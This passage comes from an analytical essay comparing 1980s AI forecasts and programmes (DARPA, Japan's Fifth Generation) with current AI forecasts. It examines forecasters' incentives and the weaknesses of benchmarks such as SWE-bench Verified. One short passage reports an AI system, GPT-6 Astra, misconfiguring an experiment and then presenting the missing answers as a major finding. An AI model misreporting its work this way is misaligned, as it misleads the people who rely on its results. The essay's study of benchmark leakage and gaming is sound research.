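| Kind of question | Direction | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Computer speed (1980s) | On time or too optimistic | Japan on time at the bottom of its range, DARPA at least six years late |
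| Language, Go and driving (1980s) | Too optimistic | Two to four times as long as planned |
| Mathematics (2016 survey) | Too pessimistic | About 26 and 40 years |
| Test scores in mathematics (2021) | Too pessimistic | Four years' expected progress in under one |
| Mathematics and language (2022 tournament) | Too pessimistic | Average of 10 to 25 per cent on what happened |
| Software test (2025) | Too optimistic | 7 to 10 percentage points |
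| AI companies' revenue (2025) | Too pessimistic | Up to a factor of two |
| Pace of *AI 2027* | Too optimistic | 65 to 90 per cent of the predicted speed |
| Driverless taxis | Too optimistic | Three years for a first service, many more for wide use |
| Replacing radiologists | Too optimistic | Had not happened nine years later |

Experts underestimated AI progress where a computer could do the whole task and check the answer, as in mathematics, and overestimated it where the task involved the physical world, rare dangers or an entire profession. A forecaster therefore cannot correct for optimism by adding ten years to every prediction. Most of the evidence for the underestimates, however, comes from one burst of progress in language models, and AI revenue does not fit the pattern. Customers had to find real uses for AI before they would pay for it, which should have taken time, but forecasters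 still predicted only about half the true figure.

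## Incentives in the 1980s and in current forecasts

Many experts of the 1980s believed their own forecasts, but their need for money also shaped what they published. The effect is easiest to see in DARPA's plan, because Roland and Shiman compared its successive drafts.

### How the 1983 plan acquired its milestones

In September 1982 Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years to spend on chips, computer design and AI. He thought these fields were ready for rapid progress, but he expected only one or two specific applications to get far in that time.

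Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, privately tested the idea on influential members of Congress and their aides. They liked it but told him that so much new money would need a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Cooper wanted to be able to tell them what DARPA would give commanders, by when, and which intermediate results would show that the work was on course. Kahn was sure that better technology would lead to useful applications, but he thought nobody could say which ones or when. He compared the demand to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find.

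Kahn's draft of May 1983 gave Cooper much of what he wanted. It covered ten years, named three military applications and promised specific levels of performance, some by particular years. But the applications got only $130.5 million of the $689 million for the first phase. A July version also stated that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which are hard to schedule.

Cooper still did not think Congress would accept the plan. While Kahn was in hospital in the late summer of 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined the agency, rewrite it. Her team worked in the offices of BDM, which was preparing a bid to provide support services to the programme. They strengthened the military applications and made the prose livelier. Kahn found the result "punchy" and "inflammatory". It still lacked dates, which he agreed to supply only if the document named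 no authors.

Kahn got the dates by asking experts where their fields might be in five or ten years with appropriate funding. Most of them belonged to the research community that DARPA already supported, so they would receive the funding themselves. They were told to emphasise the possibilities without promising the impossible. DARPA then printed their answers on time lines as objectives for particular years.

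The vision researchers did object to their dates, as described earlier, and got a compromise. Two outsiders, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, objected to more of the plan. Brooks had led the software work on IBM's best-known computers of the 1960s, and Everett was president of the defence research company MITRE. They sat on a panel that Cooper and his superior had commissioned to study military uses of the new computers, and both doubted that AI was as ready as the plan suggested. Brooks wrote that the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". He recommended building on small, cheap processors, which manufacturers were already improving, and most of the fast machines of the 1990s used such processors. But the panel reported in December 1984, a year after President Reagan had signed the programme's funding into law.

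Most other computer scientists were sceptical of the claims but said little. They considered any exaggeration DARPA's problem and worried more that all the money would go to the universities DARPA already favoured. None of them stood to lose a grant, because Congress was adding new money rather than taking it from other computing research.

### Japan as an argument for funds

Edward Feigenbaum did more than anyone else to present the Fifth Generation project as a threat. He told a House committee that the era of reasoning machines was "inevitable" and recommended DARPA, which had funded his work for years, as one of the institutions that could respond to Japan. Other computer scientists derided him as "chicken little", but Congress listened. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat.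 He recommended substantially more than the $50 million Cooper had requested to start the programme.

Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and come back believing that the Japanese were far behind the United States and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper cited the Japanese threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told the historians, and he admitted using the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress.

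The drafts support his account. In September 1982 the stated reason for the spending was competition with Japan. In May 1983 it was the Soviet Union, although the three fields of research were the same. The argument about Japan also required Americans to treat its targets as likely to be met, since competition from Japan was not much of a threat if its programme was about to fail. The Japanese targets therefore got some of their reputation as confident forecasts from Americans who wanted money for their own research.

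MITI had different reasons to aim high, since it wanted Japan to stop following other countries. A plan to match the best American computers by 1990 would have been easier to carry out, but it would not have shown leadership and would have given MITI a weaker case to present to the Ministry of Finance.

Lockheed and McDonnell paid half the cost of the Pilot's Associate, but this shows that they wanted the fighter contract more than that they believed in the project. According to the Good Science Project, Texas Instruments agreed to spend $6 million on AI software if DARPA gave it $6 million for a chip to run such programs. This is better evidence that a company believed in the technology, although the government still took half the risk.

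The companies that Cooper and Kahn visited before the programme began were unenthusiastic. Cooper thought they had no vision. American firms were setting up several joint research ventures of their own at the time, so Roland and Shiman doubt his explanation. They suggest that the companies disliked government red tape, feared antitrust law and wanted results within three to five years.

### Tests for salesmanship

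Readers can tell a sincere forecast from a sales pitch in three fairly simple ways: by comparing what people say in public with what they say in private, by comparing the forecasts of people who gain from them with those of people who don't, and by checking whether people weaken their claims after they receive funding.

All of these can mislead. People deceive themselves in private too, and those with nothing to gain may know less. Researchers may also soften their claims because they have learned something, so a retreat before any work has been done is more suspicious than one after five years of bad results.

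A forecast from someone with a clear stake in it is weak evidence for its claim, but it is not evidence against it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the head of a company would have a 0.9 probability of announcing that AGI will arrive within three years if he believed it, and a 0.6 probability if he did not. The announcement multiplies the odds that he believes it by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so a listener who started at 30 per cent should move to 39 per cent. For a forecaster with no stake, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.1. The odds then rise eightfold, and the listener should move to 77 per cent. Both updates concern only what the speaker believes, and that belief may still be wrong.

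Cooper's private statements about Japan plainly differed from his public ones, but the record on the machines is more mixed. Cooper said the plan "was for public consumption, not for private management", and Kahn did not believe anyone could predict when such results would come. But Clinton Kelly privately thought the vision schedule was too easy, so he at least was sincere. The salesmanship seems to have been more in the precise dates than in the claim that the machines were possible.

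Comparing people's views with what they stood to gain also suggests salesmanship. Feigenbaum, who stood to gain, was alarmed, while Brooks and Everett, who had no obvious stake, were doubtful. The vision researchers are the most persuasive witnesses, because they argued for slower progress in a programme that was about to pay them.

Congress funded the programme in December 1983. By July 1984 Cooper had dropped the word "Initiative" from its name, partly because it prompted Congress to ask for new results. The research could not have taught him much by then, so the change looks like a deliberate lowering of expectations. At a conference in 1985 one participant called the programme a success already: "We've got the money." However, DARPA kept requiring the land vehicle to meet its demonstration targets until late 1987, so it did not abandon its targets as soon as it had the money.

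All of this evidence is thin. The private statements are mostly recollections from the 1990s, when everyone knew that Japan had not taken over computing and it was easy to claim never to have been worried. John Alic's review of the history, *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, says the book focuses more on individuals than on institutions or policies. It also corrects some errors, including the claim that American defence spending nearly doubled in the first year of Reagan's build-up, when it rose by 18 per cent. A history organised around Cooper and Kahn will tend to explain the plan by their quarrel. But Alic stresses that the armed services had little patience with research that did not lead to weapons, and any DARPA director might have added applications for that reason.

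Hardly any private evidence on Japan is available in English. Bibel wrote that the Japanese plan included its grander vision for political reasons, but he was a visiting foreigner. At the 1981 conference, MITI's representative described the project more modestly than the technical committee did, even though he was still negotiating for its budget. An official trying to sell the project would be expected to exaggerate, but he was speaking to foreign competitors, not to the Ministry of Finance.

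### Current forecasts by stake

| Forecaster | Main stake | Forecast or target | Made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sells AI and needs investors | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Sells AI and needs investors | Target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | October 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Works for a company that sells AI | AGI in two to three years | October 2026 |
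| AI Futures Project | Influence, and a name for early dates | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus users | Their scores | AGI in the early 2030s (median) | 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Varies | 23 per cent chance of the fastest scenario for 2030 | 2025 |
| Published AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Careers in the field | Even chance of AI doing all tasks by 2047 | 2023 |
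| Superforecasters | Their records for accuracy | 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists | 2022 |

The dates in the table appear to get later as the commercial stake gets smaller, but the forecasts at the bottom are also the oldest and were made before the progress of the past three years. Comparing forecasts from the same period removes that problem. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027, while Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median of 2031 for AGI. One would expect a gap like this, of about four years, if companies exaggerate.

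By the autumn of 2026, early dates no longer came only from people selling AI. Lifland's group, which sells no AI, thought AI might well beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, while Hassabis's forecast implies 2028 or 2029. The forecasts use different definitions, so a gap of a year means little.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of that group, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. Someone willing to give up that much is unlikely to be forecasting early AGI to raise the price of OpenAI's shares.

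The forecasters are independent, but their evidence is less so, because the group's November forecasts relied heavily on METR's report about Anthropic. This reliance matters even if nobody lied, because a company can choose when to let evaluators in.

There is little good evidence on when ordinary laboratory staff expect AGI. Their informal estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are high, but many own shares. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to apply for a job building it. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that the mean of his forecast for human-level AI was 2028. In 2023, after Google had bought the company in 2014, he still gave an even chance by 2028.

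Private emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show its founders arguing in 2017 about who would control AGI. They had little reason to argue about this if they regarded AGI as a slogan. The emails are good evidence that the founders expected AGI to come, but much weaker evidence about when.

### What companies tell investors

Claims made while raising money deserve the most suspicion. In 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained a pitch in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. This forecast gave investors a reason to invest immediately, and it is too early to tell whether it was right. In April 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within the next year or two. His company xAI announced a $6 billion funding round the following month.

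Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public is harder to interpret, because American law makes a company liable to investors if the document misleads them. The filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. The filing also describes enormous benefits. One passage says AI could potentially cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease, but gives no date for these cures (Turner, 2026, *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*).

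According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic wrote in a November amendment to a filing that it might soon reach the level of AI-driven acceleration that its own safety policy treats as a threshold. It based this on internal measurements and its expectations for its next models, and said that no existing model had crossed the threshold. Sceptics cited in the report reply that such a filing is also an advertisement.

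Companies are legally liable mainly for leaving out a risk or overstating their prospects, so their lawyers have good reason to include a warning even if the danger is unlikely. A company that warns that AI may soon improve very fast is also telling investors that its product may soon be much better, which is unusual for a risk warning. Because the warning both protects and promotes the company, readers can't tell from it which purpose Anthropic had in mind.

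The company's statements elsewhere are a better check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI designing its own successors is not inevitable, and gives the date of that stage only as "20XX?". In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told an International Monetary Fund meeting that the singularity had already begun, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). "Singularity" usually means the point at which technology surpasses its makers' abilities. Clark may have meant something weaker, but his speech was much bolder than the company's written statements.

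Anthropic's spending is also evidence of what it believes. Mills puts its computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, at roughly $800 billion. Nobody commits that much without expecting demand to grow a great deal. However, Anthropic could need the computers even if AGI were 20 years away, as long as customers kept buying. Because of these commitments, the company still needs investors' confidence, even though it has about $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count. So nobody can yet check whether its claims will soften once it has the money it needs.

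### Laboratories' record on their own dates

| Statement | Made | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will write 90 per cent of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in a year (Dario Amodei, Anthropic) | March 2025 | First part missed for software in general |
| Solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI in four years (OpenAI) | July 2023 | Deadline in 2027, but OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 |
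| Systems that produce new insights will probably arrive in 2026 (Altman) | June 2025 | Met |
| AI smarter than the smartest human within two years (Musk) | April 2024 | Too vague to score |
| "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 (Anthropic) | March 2025 | Still open |

In October 2025 Amodei defended his forecast about code by saying that it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. If so, the result was impressive, but he had changed the forecast after the deadline. According to the filing, which Nolan quotes, Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share" of its code, so the share was still rising a year and a half after Amodei spoke.

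Altman's forecast was much more accurate, as AI contributed new ideas to several areas of mathematics in 2026. Five well-known statements are too few to calculate a hit rate, especially since people remember the boldest ones. But they suggest that company leaders have been more reliable about what AI would be able to do than about how quickly its use would spread, which fits the pattern of errors in other people's forecasts.

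OpenAI's safety goal is the closest parallel to the 1980s programmes. OpenAI set a deadline for the goal and promised the team working on it a share of the company's computing power. The goal helped reassure people that the company was dealing with the danger. The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders left, and one of them said publicly that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

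### Reasons to forecast late, or to sound the alarm

Some incentives discourage forecasts of early dates. A company that says its product will soon be extremely powerful invites regulation, and Nolan lists nationalisation among the political risks of Anthropic's position. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He and Nolan can both be right, since the filing's 94 pages of risks can include extinction but cover it only briefly.

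Raising alarm about AI can also bring a company influence. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic secretly circulated draft legislation to American lawmakers, and that when it leaked, an advocate of AI regulation asked why anyone should trust the company. Rules written by a leading company may suit it better than its rivals. But caution has also hurt Anthropic. After it refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. This is good evidence that Anthropic means some of what it says about danger, but it doesn't show whether the dates it forecasts are right.

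Groups that warn about AI depend on attention and donations, and early dates attract both. The AI Futures Project became famous for a scenario with 2027 in its title, but its forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, which was mildly embarrassing and gave their critics an argument. Such revisions, made against the forecaster's own interest, are better evidence of honesty than any statement of good intentions.

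Sceptics have interests as well. Someone who has written for years that AI is overrated loses face if it succeeds, and an academic whose own methods compete with neural networks has a reason to say that the field needs new ideas. Jacob Schwartz preferred parallel computing to AI when he ran DARPA's computing office, and rivalry over funding influenced the Lighthill report. These sceptics were largely right about the AI of their day despite their interests.

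### Do insiders see more?

Laboratory leaders could reply that their dates are earlier because they are better informed. They see models months before the public does, as well as experiments that are never published. The 2022 forecasting tournament provides some evidence for this view. The superforecasters had the least to gain from optimism, yet they underestimated AI progress by more than the subject experts did.

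In the 1980s, the vision researchers knew most about their own programs, but they gave later dates than Kelly, who managed the money. If inside knowledge had been the reason for the early dates, the researchers should have been the most optimistic people in the programme. It would be useful to know whether any laboratory's engineers expect the same dates as its executives, but almost nobody outside the companies has the data.

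Insiders can also underestimate their own progress, even when they have strong commercial reasons to notice it. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic conceded in an amended filing that it had failed to notice a large acceleration in its own research at the time.

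## Choice of benchmarks in the 1980s and in current forecasts

Even a forecaster with nothing to gain can go wrong by tracking the wrong number. Nobody can directly measure how close a machine is to understanding language or driving across country, so planners measure something else and hope that it rises with the ability they want. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that such a relationship tends to break down once people use the measure to guide decisions. In the 1980s, some measures were only weakly related to the desired ability even before anyone used them this way.

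### Four measures from the 1980s

JIPDEC's committee used LIPS as a proxy for progress towards machines that could reason about knowledge and language, but the unit counts every step of deduction, useful or not. In the list-reversal test that engineers used to compare Prolog machines, the usual program rebuilds the list repeatedly and needs 496 steps to reverse 30 items. A better program moves each item once onto a new list and needs 32. At 100,000 LIPS, the first program takes about 5 milliseconds and the second about 0.3, so the computer does the job about 15 times as fast with no change in its LIPS.

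The wasteful program was a sensible way to compare processors because it gave them plenty to do, but it was a poor guide to what a fast machine would do for a translator. ICOT reached 100 million LIPS, which Warren called the project's "main concrete target", but the untested assumption that speed would lead to understanding proved wrong. Warren also thought the original announcement had raised expectations that the project could never have satisfied.

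For expert systems, DARPA counted the rules a system held and how many it could fire per second. It wanted 30,000 rules and 12,000 firings a second, or up to five times that rate for simulations. These numbers were meant to indicate how much a system knew and how quickly it could use that knowledge, but both depend on how a programmer divides the knowledge into rules. A programmer could split the flat-battery rule from the car example into one rule that infers a possible electrical fault from a silent starter and another that infers a flat battery from that possible fault and dim headlights. The system would then have more rules and fire more of them to give the driver the same advice.

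DARPA knew that the unit was unreliable and warned that the rates were "for comparison purposes only", because rules late in the programme would be more complex than those of 1983, and one firing could already take tens of thousands of instructions. The rate also did not depend on whether the facts supplied to the rules were true. If a vehicle's vision software labels a shadow a ditch, the vehicle will steer round the shadow even if it fires 7,000 navigation rules a second.

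Both the Japanese and the American plans used vocabulary size, the number of words a program had stored or could tell apart, as a proxy for command of language. But much of the difficulty of language lies in how words combine. "I saw the man with the telescope" uses only common words, but a reader has to work out who had the telescope. Adding 10,000 words to a program's dictionary would not help it decide, and might give it more wrong readings to choose from.

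Even for recognising speech, where understanding matters less, vocabulary size is a poor guide to difficulty. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) recommends measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a program has to choose between at each point in a sentence. Sphinx, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon built under Strategic Computing, had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. In 1988 it got about 4 per cent of words wrong when a strict grammar left it about 20 choices, 6 per cent with 60 choices, and 29 per cent with no grammar.

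The land vehicle's demonstrations measured how far and how fast it could drive on one prepared road. They served as a proxy for driving over unfamiliar terrain, but engineers who test a vehicle hundreds of times on the same track learn mostly about that track. Roland and Shiman titled part of their account "The Tyranny of the Demonstration".

The short distance also hid how reliable the vehicle had to be. Suppose it gets through any given kilometre nine times in ten, and that trouble in one kilometre does not affect the next. A one-kilometre demonstration will then usually succeed, but the chance of completing the 50 km in DARPA's plan is

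$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

or about one in 200. For even odds of finishing, the vehicle would have to get through each kilometre 98.6 per cent of the time.

### DARPA's speech recognition tests

DARPA measured speech recognition much better, after a bad start. In 1971 it set a target of a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a misunderstanding rate below a tenth of sentences, and Carnegie Mellon's Harpy met it five years later. But each laboratory had chosen its own task and grammar. Harpy's grammar allowed about 33 possible next words at each point, and the system understood 95 per cent of its sentences. A system from the research company BBN had a slightly larger vocabulary and 196 possible next words, and it understood 44 per cent. Nobody could tell from these results which laboratory had the better method, and DARPA did not renew the programme.

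DARPA defined its 1983 speech targets more carefully. It specified the vocabulary, the kind of speaker, the strictness of the grammar and the amount of noise, but it still gave no error rate. Its researchers planned common tests in the autumn of 1986 and tried out the procedure the following March, when BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers.

The main material for these tests was Resource Management, a collection of sentences for questioning a naval database, such as "List all cruisers and their fleet identifications". By Lippmann's count, 109 people read 4,000 sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, and every laboratory could train its program on the same recordings. The main tests then used speakers the programs had never heard. Everyone calculated the same score:

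$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here S is the number of words the program got wrong, D the number it missed, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. If someone says "Are there fourteen ships at sea" and the program prints "Are there forty ships at the sea", it has got one word wrong and added another. That is two errors for six spoken words, an error rate of 33 per cent. The laboratories could not keep bad results private. Pallett, Fiscus and Garofolo (1990), for example, published one round in the proceedings of a workshop as *DARPA Resource Management Benchmark Test Results June 1990*.

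The table sets the results beside the 1983 targets. The error rates for 1992 and 1994 are approximate.

| Target (fiscal year) | Closest common test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words from a known speaker (1986) and 200 from any speaker (1989), in severe noise | None, since the main tests used quiet recordings | Not scored |
| 1,000 words, adapting to each speaker, in quiet (1988) | Resource Management | Met: 4 to 6 per cent errors in 1988, without adapting to the speaker |
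| 10,000 words from any speaker, natural grammar, moderate noise (1992) | Newspaper sentences with a 20,000-word vocabulary | About 15 per cent errors in late 1992, and 7 per cent on a harder test in 1994 |

Whether DARPA met the 10,000-word target on time depends on the error rate it had in mind. Speech engineers usually considered an error rate below 10 per cent acceptable. By that standard, DARPA met the target about two years late, with speakers reading aloud in quiet rooms.

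The word error rate guided progress because it was close to what users wanted. A program that makes fewer mistakes in a dictated letter is more useful, however it works. Many researchers had expected to need hand-written rules about sounds and grammar, but the programs that won relied on statistics from recordings. By the mid-1990s, the best of them estimated the chance of each word from the two before it, using more than 300 million words of text. If DARPA had counted phonetic rules instead of errors, the laboratories with the better method would have appeared to be falling behind.

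The researchers also kept changing the test. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* traces it from naval queries with a 1,000-word vocabulary in 1988, through newspaper sentences with vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words, to telephone conversations and news broadcasts. Each move to harder material kept people from mistaking a good score on the old test for success at speech recognition in general. NIST, the standards agency that ran the tests, later extended the approach to other fields, and its *Benchmark Tests* lists speaker recognition from 1996 and machine translation from 2001.

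The scores still made the machines look better than they were. Lippmann found that laboratories tuned their programs to each collection of recordings, and that a program tuned to one collection did worse on others. Engineers expected two to four times as many errors in the field as in a test. On clearly read strings of digits, the best machine got 0.72 per cent of the strings wrong, 80 times the 0.009 per cent that people got wrong. On telephone conversations in the mid-1990s, machines still got around 40 per cent of words wrong. A forecaster who followed only the newspaper scores would have expected good transcripts of conversation far too early, but anyone could have corrected the forecast by looking at the next test in the series.

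Common tests also produced disappointing results for DARPA on written language. In 1983 it wanted a program that could pick out and store the key events in a text with at least 95 per cent accuracy. In the early 1990s it organised common tests of a similar task, using news reports about terrorism, and the best programs found little more than half of the information. Roland and Shiman's favourable verdict on language understanding therefore looks generous, at least for text.

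### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified tests programming much as DARPA tested speech, and forecasters have relied on it heavily. It contains 500 real bugs from 12 open-source projects. An AI system receives a description of the bug and the program containing it, but not the tests its fix must pass. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems to remove bad ones. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the test and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

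Many of the tests reject good repairs. OpenAI had experienced engineers audit 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems. One problem's tests require a function name that its description never mentions. Another problem's description covers one bug, but its tests also check repairs to two others.

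Some of the answers were also in the AI systems' training data, because the projects are public and companies train on them. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems, and all three could reproduce parts of the original repairs or descriptions. Google's model did so when given only a problem's reference number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and while working on one it recalled the project's release notes.

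Bad tests lower the score and leaked answers raise it. The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, were faulty, so a good programmer who had never seen the answers could probably score no more than about 84 per cent. *AI 2027* and the AI Digest survey forecast scores of 85 and 88 per cent during 2025. Those forecasts were too high, but such a programmer probably could not have reached either score. The ceiling may also explain why the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before the audit, which observers could have mistaken for a slowdown in AI.

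OpenAI had a reason to dislike the test, since an Anthropic model held the best score. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also marks it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and the problem is common. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that of the eight benchmarks Epoch reviewed that October, one passed, three were flawed, and four had too little published information for Epoch to judge.

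Even a sound test stops being informative once systems score near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Its successor could score about the same whether it was slightly or vastly better. DARPA's speech researchers could record new sentences cheaply, but new software problems take experts a long time to write and check. Even so, OpenAI now recommends that developers pay for private ones.

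### Test scores and usable work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six AI systems 11 tasks from its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. A score of 100 per cent on a task would mean that Epoch could hand it over to AI.

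Work that meets 65 per cent of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the rest. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a major finding about the models' abilities. A grader who checked only whether the code ran would have missed this mistake.

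According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six newer systems tested in November met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. One of the AI Futures Project's methods extrapolates the research speed-up per point on an index of AI capability. If systems with equal index scores can differ this much in the amount of usable work they produce, that method's forecasts are less certain than its narrow range of dates suggests.

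Epoch's test is also biased. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-drawing task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the group keeps removing tasks that AI has learned to do, the remaining ones will always look hard to automate.

The Remote Labor Index sets a similar standard, using paid freelance projects such as architectural drawings, videos and web applications. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system completed 2.5 per cent of projects acceptably when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8 per cent. Both figures are low for systems that do so well on tests, but the roughly sixfold rise shows progress.

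In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Neither releases nor downloads are a perfect measure of useful output, because a release may contain more than it used to and downloads depend on how much software people want. But anyone who used coding activity as a measure of finished software could have overestimated the gain sixfold.

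*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. It followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI, and the number of code changes per developer did double. Developers can raise that number by splitting their work into smaller changes, much as a programmer can raise an expert system's rule count by splitting its rules. But the share of changes that they later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was probably not much worse than the old.

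### Do METR's task lengths carry over to untidy work?

Ordinary work involves vague instructions, other people's half-documented code and changing goals, unlike most of the tasks behind METR's time horizons. On METR's newer tasks, AI did worse where the work needed judgement, but that finding does not measure the difference in hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) allows a rough estimate. The company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23 per cent. Rearranging METR's formula turns a success rate p on tasks of length t into a time horizon:

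$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the typical task took three hours and β was 0.6, as it is for Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon on work at OpenAI was about 24 minutes in March and 2.3 hours in October. The best recent systems have a horizon of about a working week on test tasks, roughly 17 times the October figure. At the recent rate of doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon on test tasks would be about 15 months ahead of the horizon on work at OpenAI.

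The gap is large, but the horizon in real work seems to be growing quickly too. By this calculation, it rose almost sixfold in seven months, doubling every 2.8 months. If β is 1 instead, the doubling time is 4.6 months. The doubling time for test tasks falls between these two figures, so they don't show that real work is falling further behind.

If the lag stays at 15 months, it only delays the forecasts. An extrapolation that has AI finishing year-long test tasks in July 2028 would have it finishing year-long real work tasks around October 2029. But these estimates depend on which tasks OpenAI's staff chose to give to agents. The success rate would have risen without any gain in ability if staff learned during the summer what an agent was good at. If success led them to try harder tasks, the figures understate the gain.

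### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the lag is getting worse. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results, so if they are right, forecasts that rely on these evaluations will predict automation too early. They still take the prospect of AI improving itself seriously and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly.

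Training could plausibly produce such a gap, because developers teach AI systems partly by letting them attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. A computer can mark millions of attempts at a proof, or at a program that has to pass tests, but it can't mark research plans as reliably, and it may take a year to find out whether a plan was any good.

Kapoor and colleagues also ran a trial in which AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. The rejections are good evidence of a gap, but one round can't show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trial with better systems.

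Whether the gap grows also depends on how one measures it. Suppose scores on a checkable test rise from 50 to 95 per cent while scores on an open-ended one rise from 2.5 to 16 per cent. The difference grows from 47.5 points to 79, but the ratio falls from 20 to about 6. The most useful measure for a forecaster is how many months open-ended work lags behind checkable work, and hardly anyone has tracked that over time. The OpenAI figures come closest, and the lag in them appears fairly steady.

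The remaining weaknesses of current models may be getting harder to test for, because someone has to describe a failure before a benchmark can measure it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Anthropic's newest models "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He finds that they still fall well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that these weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer just simple errors or invented facts.

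Mathematics is the best evidence that high scores can reflect something real, because a solved problem is not a proxy for anything else. ICOT's LIPS mattered only if they led to useful programs, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is already real mathematics. Another AI-made proof settled a problem in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version.

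Unlike the problems in SWE-bench Verified, these had no published answers for the systems to remember, and mathematicians had chosen them for their importance long before any machine could attempt them. Proofs are among the easiest results to check, though, so they may reveal little about open-ended work.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that ease of checking is only part of the explanation. Its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Code is usually easier to check, so a forecaster who sorted tasks only by whether a computer could mark them would have expected the opposite result.

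## How much weight the 1980s record should carry in a forecast

A forecaster can use the 1980s programmes as data through reference-class forecasting, which means finding past cases similar to the new one, counting how often each outcome occurred, and starting from those frequencies before considering anything special about the new case.

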